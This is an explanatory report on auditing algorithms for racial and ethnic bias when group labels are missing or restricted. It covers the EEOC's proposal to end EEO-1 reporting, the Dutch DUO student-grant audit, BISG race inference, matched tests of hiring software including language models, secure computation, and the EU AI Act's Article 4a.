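The EEOC (2026) majority argues that reporting meant to reveal discrimination "may have the unintended effect of promoting, rather than reducing, discrimination". Employers who see they have few women or Black managers may assume that the agency will pursue them, and may favour those groups to protect themselves. Others may do so because they think the law requires equal results, when it requires only equal opportunity. An employer with balanced numbers may wrongly conclude that it has no discrimination to look for.

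The proposal cites recent court cases in support. In one, an appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find that Novant, a health-care company, had fired a White male executive because of his race or sex. Novant had been trying to increase the number of women and Black people in leadership. In another, a court refused to dismiss a White man's claim that IBM had fired him while it was paying executives to meet targets for the make-up of its staff.

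The majority also objects to the categories. In 1966 employers had to count only four minority groups and were told on the form to judge by appearance. By the early 1970s the EEOC counted people with origins in South-East Asia as White in some of its reports, and in 1978 it moved them to "Asian or Pacific Islander". The majority sees these changes as signs that the categories are arbitrary. It adds that the categories encourage stereotypes and direct attention to some kinds of discrimination at the expense of others. For example, an investigator can use the reports to compare Asian workers with White ones, but not Koreans with Indians.

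The majority argues that the form is unconstitutional because it makes employers classify people by race. American courts allow the government to impose racial classifications only for a compelling purpose and by narrowly tailored means. According to the majority, the reports fail this test because they cover every large employer, although many face no relevant complaint in a given year. Employers can also assign a race to workers who decline to state one. The majority would prefer to wait for a complaint against an employer and then demand that employer's records.

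Finally, the majority calls the reports expensive. It estimates that the EEO-1 costs the agency about $3.9 million a year and employers $273 million.

The argument about categories is partly right. In the pymetrics data, too, the label "Asian" combined people whom a model could treat very differently. But this is as much a reason to use better categories as to use none. A manager who rejects applicants with Asian names does so regardless of the official definition of "Asian", so even a crude category can reveal the resulting disparity.

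The evidence that reporting causes discrimination is weak. Novant and IBM may have discriminated to meet targets, but the proposal does not trace either company's actions to the federal form. Both could have counted their own staff and set targets without it. The constitutional argument is also open to dispute. The majority acknowledges that in 2000 a federal court rejected a challenge to the census's race question, distinguishing collecting racial data from using it to treat people differently. It replies that its own categories go beyond data collection because officials use such categories to pick winners and losers.

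### The opponents' case

Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the proposal and accused the majority of "kneecapping its ability to protect workers" (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). At a public hearing on 11 August, 16 of the 22 witnesses opposed the change, DirectEmployers (2026) reports. Joshua Roffman and Alissa Horvitz, the lawyers who wrote that article, advise employers and say that in decades of helping to prepare employers' demographic reports, they have never seen one lead an employer to favour minorities. Their experience is relevant, but they sell this service and so have an interest in keeping the reports, and clients may not tell them about illegal preferences.

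They also accuse the government of inconsistency. While the EEOC was calling the collection of race data potentially unconstitutional, the Department of Education was requiring some universities to report their applicants' race and sex because it hoped to find illegal preferences in admissions. If labels can expose discrimination against White university applicants, they can also expose discrimination against White employees. The EEOC majority believes such discrimination is common, but it is proposing to give up data that could help prove it.

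The two sides describe the cost of filing very differently. Roffman and Horvitz point out that, by the EEOC's own estimate, an employer with one site needs only 45 minutes a year to file and one with several sites needs 200 minutes. But the 200-minute figure is for the most common type of multi-site employer. The average one has about 31 sites besides its headquarters and would need nearly 80 hours on the same assumptions. The EEOC's stated total is also $90 million more than the roughly $183 million produced by the proposal's own figures of 5.2 million hours and an hourly wage of $34.87. The true cost is probably much more than the opponents imply and may be well below the majority's total.

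The strongest objection is to the plan to rely on complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know how many others of their race the employer rejected. This is especially true when software does the screening. None of the Black applicants in the pymetrics study could have worked out from their own results that the software was recommending others more often. The EEO-1 leaves out applicants, so it would not have revealed this either, but it can give investigators a reason to ask for applicant records.

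Those records may not exist, because the proposal would remove the duty to keep the racial data needed for the reports. Employers would still have to preserve any personnel records they make, normally for a year, and the EEOC could still demand them during an investigation. Apprenticeship programmes would no longer have to record applicants' race and sex, which is close to the data that a bias audit needs. The 1978 guidelines separately require employers to keep hiring records by race, but the EEOC has also moved to rescind those guidelines. If both changes take effect, an investigator responding to a complaint could find that the employer had kept every application but never recorded anyone's race.

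Employers could still choose to ask for labels, and Roffman and Horvitz advise them to do so while keeping the answers from recruiters and supervisors. State laws may also fill part of the gap. Massachusetts began requiring workforce reports in 2025, and a similar law takes effect in Colorado on 1 July 2027, according to Brightmine's *EEO-1 Reporting Likely to End* (2026). California and Illinois already collect data on workers' demographics and pay. An employer with offices in all four states might have to file more forms than it does now.

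### A partial parallel with Rwanda

The EEOC majority and Rwanda's government both say that official categories help keep people divided. They also argue that the state has no duty to continue using those categories, because officials created or reshaped them.

The two policies have very different histories. Rwanda's government stopped recording ethnicity after killers had used identity cards to select their victims. The American reports began two years after Congress banned discrimination at work, to show whether employers were obeying the ban. The majority uses "misuse of data" mainly to mean employers favouring some groups over others, and does not claim that anyone has used the reports to find and harm people.

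A closer Rwandan parallel is Habyarimana's school quotas, which used population figures to limit Tutsi places. The EEOC majority fears that American employers will use their own workforce figures to set racial targets. But Rwanda's quotas were government policy, whereas American law generally forbids employers to use quotas. A worker who loses a job to an illegal quota may need workforce data to prove it.

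An EEO-1 report also carries less risk than the employer's personnel files. The report resembles a census table, so only very small counts are likely to identify anyone, while the files record race alongside employees' names. Ending the reports would remove only the safer record, unless employers also stopped asking about race.

The American proposal is much narrower than Rwanda's policy of not recognizing ethnicity. The majority says that its views apply only to the EEOC's use of racial categories, so the census can keep asking about race. Researchers can also ask Americans their race without fear of prosecution for divisionism. They could still estimate how many Black managers the country has, but they would lose their main source on which companies employ those managers.

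If the federal reports end, researchers may also be able to use census surveys to compare how Black workers' access to management changes in Massachusetts and Colorado with how it changes in states without reports. Rwanda never allowed such a comparison. The results would need careful interpretation, because the states differ in many other ways and companies often operate in several of them. But they would provide some evidence on whether reporting reduces discrimination or, as the majority fears, encourages it.

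### Labels without a duty to act

Labels can reveal a gap, but the organisation that caused it may have no reason to close it. Suppose a car lender's program approves 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, largely because it favours people who have lived at one address for a long time. Under disparate-impact liability, the lender must justify this rule, for instance by showing that it predicts repayment. The lender may still lose if another method would work as well with a smaller gap. Without that liability, a lender that did not intend the gap can leave the program alone. Replacing it would cost money, and the lender might worry that changing it because of race would look like discrimination.

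Employers may soon be in a similar position. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the EEOC majority cites that order as a further reason to end the reports. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Civil Rights Act, but they would need to discover the gap and pay for the case. In June 2026 the Justice Department also published an opinion on whether such liability is constitutional.

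Labels would still have some value under a law that covered only intentional discrimination. If a lender charged Black borrowers more than White borrowers with the same credit score, income and loan, an auditor with labels could find this, and a court might infer intent. Publicity can also pressure a company that faces no legal penalty. GAO cites critics of Regulation B, some of whom believe that publishing the mortgage data made lenders less likely to discriminate. That is plausible, but mortgage lenders also faced inspections and lawsuits, so their behaviour does not show what publicity would achieve alone.

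Banning discrimination without collecting race data has also worked poorly. The law has prohibited car lenders from discriminating by race since the 1970s, but regulators have had no routine way to check whether they comply.

Under Regulation B's self-test rules, lenders could collect labels, test their own decisions and generally keep the results from regulators, but hardly any did. This gives little reason to expect that ending liability would make companies more willing to look for gaps, even though finding one would carry less legal risk.

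## Audits in which the developer does not hold the labels

Most American lenders have no race labels, and neither do their potential auditors. An organisation without labels can still face a full audit if another body has them, as happened in the Netherlands in 2024. The Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, did not record students' migration background, so its auditors obtained grouped figures from the national statistics office. They found that in 2014 DUO had picked students with roots outside Europe for fraud checks about six times as often as students of Dutch origin.

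### DUO's risk profile

Dutch students could claim a grant for living away from their parents, and some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. According to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, the profile used the student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher on a scale from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk.

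The profile did not use names, nationalities or birthplaces. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the system followed fixed rules, did not learn from data and used no artificial intelligence.

DUO's staff then went through each region's list of students in order of risk score and chose whom to check. They had instructions to leave out student houses, for example. They also considered how many people lived at an address relative to its floor area.

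In 2023 journalists reported that students with a migration background were heavily overrepresented among those accused of fraud. The early evidence relied on surnames and personal assessments because nobody had firm figures, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

### Grouped figures from the statistics office

DUO could not produce those figures itself, but Statistics Netherlands had data on where residents and their parents were born. DUO gave it data on eight sets of students, including their citizen service numbers, according to *DUO CUB*, a copy of an online repository by the non-profit Algorithm Audit. The statistics office returned tables showing how many students in each set had a Dutch, European or non-European background.

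Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) lists 1,401 groups of students. Some groups combined all three inputs, for example university students aged 19 or 20 who lived 10 to 20 kilometres from their parents. Others covered students in one risk category or students staff had selected for a check. Statistics Netherlands rounded the counts to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups of fewer than ten people.

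DUO and the auditors therefore never saw an individual student's label. But the statistics office received DUO's records on individual students and could link each student to their origin, so students' privacy depended on the office keeping that information confidential.

The labels also measured something narrower than ethnicity. If a student and both parents were born in the Netherlands, the student counted as Dutch, even if all four grandparents came from Morocco. An official who judged people by their surnames might have treated such a student differently, and the audit would not have detected it.

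### What the auditors found

About 248,650 students received the grant in February 2014, and 22% of them had a non-European background. The table compares their chances with those of students of Dutch origin.

| Outcome in 2014 | Non-European background compared with Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The profile rated the student high risk | 2.0 times as likely |
| Staff selected the student for a check | 6.2 times as likely |
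| Inspectors visited and found no misuse | 3.0 times as likely |

Staff selected only 2,810 students, including about 3.2% of those with a non-European background and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin.

The profile's inputs acted as proxies for a non-European background. At the two lowest levels of vocational education, 63% of grant recipients had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. Students with a non-European background were also more likely to live near their parents. These students tended to be older, and the profile gave older students lower scores, but this did not cancel out the effect of the other two inputs.

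Staff then widened the gap when they chose which students to check. Among students whom the profile had rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice was responsible, but it did not investigate how this gap arose. The instructions could have caused it, for instance if students of Dutch origin were more likely to live in student houses.

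An audit of the profile alone would have missed most of the problem, and nearly all of it in 2019. That year, the profile rated students with a non-European background as high risk slightly less often than students of Dutch origin. Many students born outside Europe fell into an "unknown" category because DUO had no address for their parents. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

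The figures cannot show whether one group misused the grant more. If a tenth of each group had broken the rules and staff had picked students at random within each group, the 2014 checks would have caught about 178 students with a non-European background and 93 of Dutch origin, even though there were more than three times as many students of Dutch origin. DUO also checked a random sample of students that year, which avoids this problem, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

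### Repayment and random checks

The government had admitted indirect discrimination, roughly the European equivalent of disparate impact, in March 2024, two months before the grouped figures arrived. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, relied on a study of migration figures by postcode from the accounting firm PwC and accepted that DUO had designed its checks without a sound basis. Condemning the system therefore did not require individual labels. The grouped figures, from Statistics Netherlands, established the size of the gap and showed that staff selection had widened it. Dijkgraaf told parliament they suggested that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought".

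In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every fine and repayment order from the risk-based checks. In April 2026 the education ministry accepted liability for the harm in a letter, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026). It will offer €500 each to about 12,000 students who were visited by inspectors but not penalized, and €2,000 plus interest each to about 10,000 who were penalized. The ministry expects this to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. Some of the money will go to students who really were living at home, because the government considers all the evidence from these visits unlawful.

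Since June 2023 DUO has chosen students for checks at random. Everyone has the same chance of selection, so nobody needs labels to test that step for bias, although inspectors could still treat groups differently during visits. Random checks also catch less fraud per visit than a good risk profile would. DUO is working on a new profile but lacks enough clean data to validate it, according to the ministry's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026).

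Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission on discrimination has advised the government to stop this kind of profiling and check people at random or check everyone. The education minister has promised an independent review before DUO introduces its new system. Reviewers will be able to use a new Dutch technical agreement on testing profiling algorithms for bias, which NL Digital Government announced in July 2026.

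### Looking for a disadvantaged group without labels

Holstege and colleagues, several of whom work for Algorithm Audit, also tested whether software could have found the problem without migration data. Their program repeatedly splits people into clusters with similar characteristics, looking for clusters with unusually good or bad results. They ran it on 214,599 students from 2014, leaving out those in the "unknown" category.

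The program found three clusters. In one, the profile had rated 50% of the students high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the others. Students in this cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. The researchers used the grouped figures to estimate that 41% of them had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two clusters.

The program found that the profile gave high scores to vocational students who lived near their parents, which anyone could have learned by reading the profile's rules. The method would be more useful for a complicated model whose rules nobody can read. But in either case, the clusters don't show whether the people in them belong to a protected group. The researchers present the program as a starting point for human experts, and in the DUO case the link between the worst-treated cluster and migration came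 from the statistics office's data.

### Inferring race from surname and address

Where no statistics office will match records, an auditor can estimate each person's race. The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that US regulators use it in fair-lending audits. It combines two clues:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

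The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's members who live in that area.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 60% to group B. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of everyone in group A and 0.005% of everyone in group B.

| | Surname | Area | Product | Probability |
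|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 ÷ 0.00011 = about 0.73 |
| Group B | 0.6 | 0.00005 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 ÷ 0.00011 = about 0.27 |

Based on the surname alone, group B was more likely, but adding the address makes group A more likely. An auditor would normally count this applicant as 0.73 of a person in group A and 0.27 in group B, instead of assigning a single label.

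Even perfectly accurate probabilities of group membership can obscure a gap between groups. For example, a screening program might advance 30% of group A and 55% of group B in each of two sets of 100 applicants. Each applicant in the first set has an 80% chance of belonging to group A, and each applicant in the second has a 20% chance.

| | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Total advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
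| First set | 24 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 35 of 100 |
| Second set | 6 of 20 | 44 of 80 | 50 of 100 |
| True selection rate | 30% | 55% | |
| Rate the auditor estimates | 38% | 47% | |

The auditor estimates group A's rate by adding 0.8 × 35 and 0.2 × 50, which gives 38 successes among an expected 100 people. The true impact ratio is 0.55, but the estimated ratio is 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. The estimated ratio is too high because each set mixes the two groups, so the method credits some of group B's successes to group A. If the program's decisions had depended only on surname and area, the estimate would have been exact.

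*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) finds that methods for estimating disparities without recorded race often underestimate them, and proposes a statistical correction. Underestimates are a particular problem in an audit because they favour the organisation being audited.

### Errors in the estimates, and the Rwandan problem

According to *STRATA* (2025), studies often put BISG's overall accuracy in the low-to-mid 80% range. The method errs systematically, often misclassifying members of racial minorities who live in affluent areas as White. In small-business lending, such errors distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43%.

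One reason is that the formula assumes a person's surname, once their race is known, reveals nothing more about where they live. Greengard and Gelman (2023) show in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* that this is often false and causes systematic errors. For example, Vietnamese and Korean people both count as Asian, but someone called Nguyen is more likely to live in a Vietnamese neighbourhood than in a Korean one. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census tables behind the formula are also flawed, because the census often undercounts minorities and its surname files omit many of their rarer names.

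Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) can estimate a person's race without a label for that person, but only if a census has asked other people their race and published the answers by surname and area. Anyone can use those tables to estimate the race of everyone on a list of names and addresses, so the method offers little protection against the misuse of group data.

Estimating ethnicity from names and neighbourhoods would probably fail in Rwanda. Hutu and Tutsi share many names, and Rwandans traditionally give each child a name of its own instead of a family surname. The groups also live in the same neighbourhoods. If neither names nor neighbourhoods separate the groups, the method gives everyone the same probability of being Tutsi, equal to the Tutsi share of the population. The estimated selection rates for Hutu and Tutsi would then be identical even if a program rejected every Tutsi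 applicant, and the auditor would wrongly clear it.

A person's area might be a weak clue to their ethnicity, because the Tutsi share of the population used to vary between prefectures, but the last ethnic counts predate the genocide and the refugee movements that followed it. Eligibility for the survivors' fund, the proxy in Blouin and Mukand's radio study, would be a better clue. However, someone who wanted to find Tutsi could also use any clue accurate enough for a reliable audit.

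### Matched applications

A second method uses fictitious applicants. The tester submits pairs of applications that are identical except for a name associated with one group or the other, then compares the results over many pairs. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names typical of White Americans had a 50% higher reply rate than those with names typical of Black Americans (about 9.7% compared with 6.5%).

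Researchers now run the same test on AI systems. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on matched résumés. Most of the significant racial gaps favoured the Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points. Only one model favoured the White names, and it also favoured men.

Other tests have reached different conclusions. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a large experiment in which several models gave lower scores to Black men's names and higher scores to women's. Studies of Indian names also disagree. One found that models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often, while another found no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

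Some of this disagreement may come from the tests. A language model can change its answer when someone rewords the instructions or reverses the order of two candidates. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 audit of hiring, lending and triage in which ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects. A careful tester therefore shows every pair in both orders and repeats the test with different wording.

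Because the test applications differ only in the name, a reliable gap in their results must come from the name. The developer cannot attribute it to differences in qualifications, as it could with a gap in selection rates. The test also reveals nothing about any real applicant, and an outsider can run it if the system accepts test applications.

The great weakness of a matched test is that it finds only discrimination triggered by the detail the tester changes. DUO's profile used students' course, age and distance from their parents, but not their names, so changing a name would never have changed a score. A matched test that varied names would therefore have cleared the profile, even though it was twice as likely to rate students with a non-European background high risk. The test would also have cleared the pymetrics models, which never received applicants' names.

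A tester could also vary addresses or schools, but would first need to suspect that they were proxies for group membership. Without labels, the tester would have to guess which addresses and schools were more common in each group.

Matched tests may not show how a live system treats real applicants. They usually give both candidates the same qualifications, whereas real applicants from different groups may differ in work history, education and the jobs they choose. Results for a bare language model may not apply to a product in which an employer has added its own instructions and filters. A test of the software also does not measure how managers use its recommendations, and in the DUO case the gap grew most at the human step.

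*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that moving from older software to language models has changed what auditors need to test but has not solved the auditing problem.

### Secure computation

Sometimes one organisation has the decisions, another has the labels, and neither may show its records to the other. Secure computation lets them calculate group totals anyway. Suppose an employer knows which of 1,000 applicants its program advanced, and a trusted charity knows their groups. One version works like this:

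1. Each side encrypts its list of applicants' code numbers with its own secret key, then encrypts the other side's list too. The order of encryption does not affect the result, so the same applicant ends up with the same scrambled code on both lists. The two sides can match rows without revealing who is in them.
2. The employer records each decision as 1 for "advanced" or 0 for "rejected" and encrypts it in a way that allows someone to add up the numbers without reading them.
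3. The charity adds the encrypted decisions for everyone in group A and returns the encrypted total.
4. The employer decrypts the total and gets 60. Since group A has 200 applicants, its selection rate is 30%.

The employer learns each group's total but no individual's label, and the charity learns no individual's result.

Even when the labels are encrypted, the totals can reveal a person's group. If the employer runs the calculation on all 1,000 applicants, it learns that 200 belong to group A. If it then leaves out one applicant and the total drops to 199, it knows that applicant belongs to group A.

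The usual remedy is to add a small random number to each total. Suppose the random numbers have an average size of two. The employer might see 201 the first time and 202 the second, and would learn very little about the missing applicant. With a standard choice of random numbers, any published total would be at most about 1.65 times as likely with that applicant in group A as without. This kind of guarantee is called differential privacy.

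The error mainly distorts results for small groups. An error of two changes group A's selection rate from 30% to 29% or 31%. If a group had only ten applicants and the program advanced four, the same error would change its rate from 40% to 20% or 60%. The guarantee also weakens if someone can repeat the calculation many times, because the random numbers average out. Statistics Netherlands' rounding to the nearest ten is a cruder protection that would usually hide a change of one person, but not if the true count fell from 65 to 64.

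### LinkedIn's system

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's use of secure computation to test how its AI ranks people of different races. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have reported their race in a voluntary survey. LinkedIn tried to correct statistically for these members having chosen to answer. The correction gave the right direction of bias, but the size was hard to estimate.

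It now combines the survey answers with BISG estimates, which it creates for each test and then deletes. One team holds the racial estimates and another holds the AI system's scores and results. They exchange only encrypted data, and the second team decrypts only the totals.

LinkedIn also randomises the survey answers before the calculation. Each answer has some chance of changing to one of the other five racial categories. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of staying the same and a 10% chance of switching to each other category. If 200 of 1,000 people belong to group A, about 180 will be recorded as members, made up of 100 of the 200 true members and 80 of the other 800 people. An auditor who knows these chances can estimate the original 200 but cannot be sure of any individual's true answer.

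*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the method, whose demonstrations skipped part of the encryption. By 2026 LinkedIn had run the full process on two of its ranking systems. This is good evidence that the method works on a large commercial service, though errors in BISG still affect the results.

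Airbnb has built a related system to measure racial gaps in whether hosts accept bookings, and Meta has built one that uses BISG to test who sees its advertisements. Both companies involve outside organisations, whereas both of LinkedIn's teams work for LinkedIn. LinkedIn's encryption therefore protects members against a curious employee, but less well against management, which controls both teams. A government could also bypass the encryption by demanding the original survey answers or running BISG itself on members' names and addresses.

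An outside label-holder would be harder for the developer to control. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) proposes such an arrangement for monitoring hiring software in use. The employer and a trusted third party each supply random-looking pieces of the data, and the calculation combines the pieces without either side seeing the whole. Applicants would donate their labels, and the paper warns that those who do may not be typical. Secure computation cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample, so an audit could still suffer from the selective reporting that might have distorted the pymetrics results.

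### Which methods still need labels

| Method | What it reveals, and to whom | Labels that must exist somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a statistics office | Group rates to the developer and auditor; individual records to the office | Each person's group or origin |
| Surname and address | A probability for each person to whoever runs it | Census tables by surname and area |
| Matched applications | The effect of a name to the tester; nothing about real applicants | None for applicants, but the tester must know which names suggest which group |
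| Secure computation | Group totals to the developer; no individual decisions to the label-holder | A label or estimate for each person |
| Clustering | Which kinds of people get bad results, to the auditor | None to find the clusters, but some to tell whether they match a protected group |

Only matched applications and clustering can run without labels or estimates of group membership for the people being examined, and neither can measure the gap between two groups of real applicants. The other three methods keep the labels away from the developer, which prevents some kinds of misuse, but someone must still have asked people their group or their origins.

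European law makes this division of work attractive because it forbids organisations to use data on ethnic origin unless they meet strict conditions. But the division depends on having a body like Statistics Netherlands. Rwanda's statistics institute could not do the matching for a Rwandan employer, because it has no current ethnic labels. The employer would have to find someone whom applicants trusted with information about their ethnicity, and persuade enough of them to disclose it.

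## The European Union's permission to use sensitive data for bias testing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally prohibits organisations from using special category data, which includes information about a person's ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. The ban also covers bias audits of hiring programs and other systems. Since July 2026, Article 4a of the EU's AI Act has allowed, under strict conditions, organisations that develop or use AI systems to process this data to detect and correct bias.

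The ban on processing special category data never covered sex or age, so an employer can usually compare men's and women's selection rates under ordinary data protection rules. Ethnicity, religion and disability are much harder to audit because the ban covers ethnicity, religion and health data, and disability usually counts as health data.

### The exception in the 2024 AI Act

The GDPR has several exceptions. One is explicit consent, but European data protection authorities doubt that job applicants can freely refuse a request from a prospective employer. Another lets EU or national law permit the use of special category data for reasons of "substantial public interest".

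EU legislators relied on the public-interest exception when they adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 10(5) of the Act let providers of high-risk AI systems use special category data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a university place or social benefits. Under *Article 10*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these providers must also look for harmful biases in their data and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

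Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a on 27 July. The European Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a package meant to simplify the Act.

The new article covers many more organisations. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system in their work. An employer that builds its own screening program is both.

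| Organisation | Could it have relied on Article 10(5)? | Can it rely on Article 4a? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes | Yes |
| Deployer of a high-risk system, such as an employer using bought software | No | Yes |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | No | Yes |
| Independent auditor or researcher | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### The conditions in Article 4a

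The main test is whether using the data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The bias must also be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A music service checking whether its recommendations suited one religious group slightly better than another would probably fail this test. A lender that feared its program was rejecting qualified Roma applicants would have a much better case.

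Strict necessity also limits how much data an organisation can use. In the earlier example of a biased screening program, labels from a random quarter of the 1,000 applicants were enough to reveal the gap. An employer that labelled all 1,000 would need to explain why a sample would not have worked.

Article 4a then sets six conditions, all of which apply to every organisation that relies on it.

An organisation may use sensitive data for bias testing only if it cannot test effectively with other data, including synthetic (artificial) or anonymised data. An employer that suspects a program marks down Turkish names can test this with matched fictitious applications, so it would struggle to justify collecting real applicants' ethnicity for that purpose alone. But such a test can miss bias that comes from addresses or schools. Synthetic records modelled on real applicants may not help either.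 The European Disability Forum points out in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal* that they can reproduce the biases and gaps in the original data. Making them would also require real ethnicity labels, because a computer cannot copy the relationship between ethnicity and address without records of both.

Grouped figures could be enough to test for bias in some countries. If a national statistics office can match an organisation's decisions to people's origins, as happened with the Dutch student grants, the organisation may not need to hold any labels itself.

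The organisation must put technical limits on re-use of the data, apply state-of-the-art security, and use privacy measures such as replacing names with codes.

**Controlled access.** Only authorised people may see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation must document who has access.

Article 4a bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. This limits one of the main ways such data gets repurposed, although a later government could change the law, as the wartime history of population registers shows. The ban also makes independent audits harder. Pymetrics shared race labels with outside researchers, but a European vendor could not use Article 4a to do the same.

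The article does not define "other parties". Data protection law distinguishes contractors who handle data only on an organisation's instructions from outsiders who use it for their own purposes. An auditor working as such a contractor might therefore be allowed to see the labels, but a researcher who wanted to publish independent findings probably would not. Sometimes the organisation can avoid sharing the labels. If an employer holds the labels and a software vendor holds the scores, the vendor can send the scores to the employer, since scores are not normally special category data.

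The organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. If a test finds no bias, it must delete the data when the retention period ends. The organisation sets that period itself, within the GDPR's general rule against keeping data longer than necessary. Early deletion protects applicants from leaks, but an applicant who sues two years later may find that the labels no longer exist.

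The organisation must record why it needed special category data and why other data would not work. Data protection authorities can ask to see this record. Article 4a does not require the organisation to publish the record or the test results.

### A permission without a general duty to test

Article 4a removes a legal obstacle to bias testing, but most organisations do not have to use it. Its second paragraph, which covers all deployers and the providers of systems that are not high-risk, expressly creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. Only providers of high-risk systems will have that duty under the AI Act, and even they have no explicit duty to collect labels. A provider could use synthetic data and argue that this met its obligations.

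An employer that never tests its software can still break the law, because EU law prohibits indirect discrimination at work whether or not the employer knows about it. But a rejected applicant needs some evidence of discrimination before a court will require the employer to justify itself, and an employer with no group labels is unlikely to generate any. Testing could therefore make an employer more likely to lose a case.

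Few organisations are likely to test for bias voluntarily under Article 4a. Hardly any American lenders ran self-tests under Regulation B, even though they could generally keep the results from regulators, and Article 4a offers no such protection.

### A recruiter with no ethnicity data

Suppose a recruitment agency screens applicants with a program bought from a vendor. Staff notice that people with Turkish surnames rarely reach an interview, but the agency has never recorded anyone's ethnicity. As a deployer, the agency can rely on Article 4a. Its suspicion is probably enough to begin testing, because the article refers to "possible biases" and sets no standard of evidence.

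The agency first sends the program matched applications that differ only in the surname, and the scores are the same. The program may still be using a proxy, such as an address, so the agency can now reasonably argue that it needs real labels. It could get them from three sources.

| Source of labels | Does Article 4a allow it? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Asking applicants | Probably | The article does not mention collecting new data |
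| Inferring ethnicity from names or addresses | Possibly | The labels may be too inaccurate to count as strictly necessary |
| Using clues already in applications | Possibly | Separate GDPR rules restrict repurposing |

The word "process" in Article 4a arguably covers collecting new labels, because the GDPR defines processing to include collecting data, and the AI Act works alongside the GDPR without defining the word differently. The groups that criticised Article 4a also assumed that it covered collection. However, the article allows processing only "exceptionally", and neither it nor the legislators' explanation mentions asking people for information that an organisation does not have. The broader reading is more convincing, because an organisation with no labels may be unable to detect bias in any other way. Even so, the word "exceptionally" makes it doubtful that the agency could put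 an ethnicity question on every application form indefinitely.

Even on the broader reading, the agency cannot make applicants answer, because Article 4a lifts a ban on using the data but gives nobody the power to demand it. This affects how many people the agency needs to ask. If it asked a random 250 applicants and 40% replied, about the share of pymetrics applicants who had reported their race, it would have 100 labels. With the selection rates from the earlier example, a typical result would be six of 20 people advanced from the smaller group and 44 of 80 from the larger one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 13 tries, so the result would not normally be considered statistically significant. If the agency asked all 1,000 applicants and 40% replied, the typical result would be 24 of 80 and 176 of 320, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. The agency could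 therefore argue that asking everyone was strictly necessary, although the people who replied might not be typical.

The GDPR's ban also covers inferred labels. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, is special category data, and the same reasoning would apply to an ethnicity guessed from a surname. Article 4a could permit the guess, since inferring a label is a form of processing. But the method used in American audits needs census tables of race by surname and area, and countries such as France and Germany do not ask about race in their censuses. The agency would have to use lists of typical Turkish names instead. These would miss some people of Turkish descent and include others by mistake, for instance when someone takes a spouse's surname.

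If the applicants had recorded video interviews, the agency might also consider software that estimates ethnicity from faces. The AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images. It is unclear whether interview videos labelled for an audit would qualify, so the agency would take a serious legal risk by using the software.

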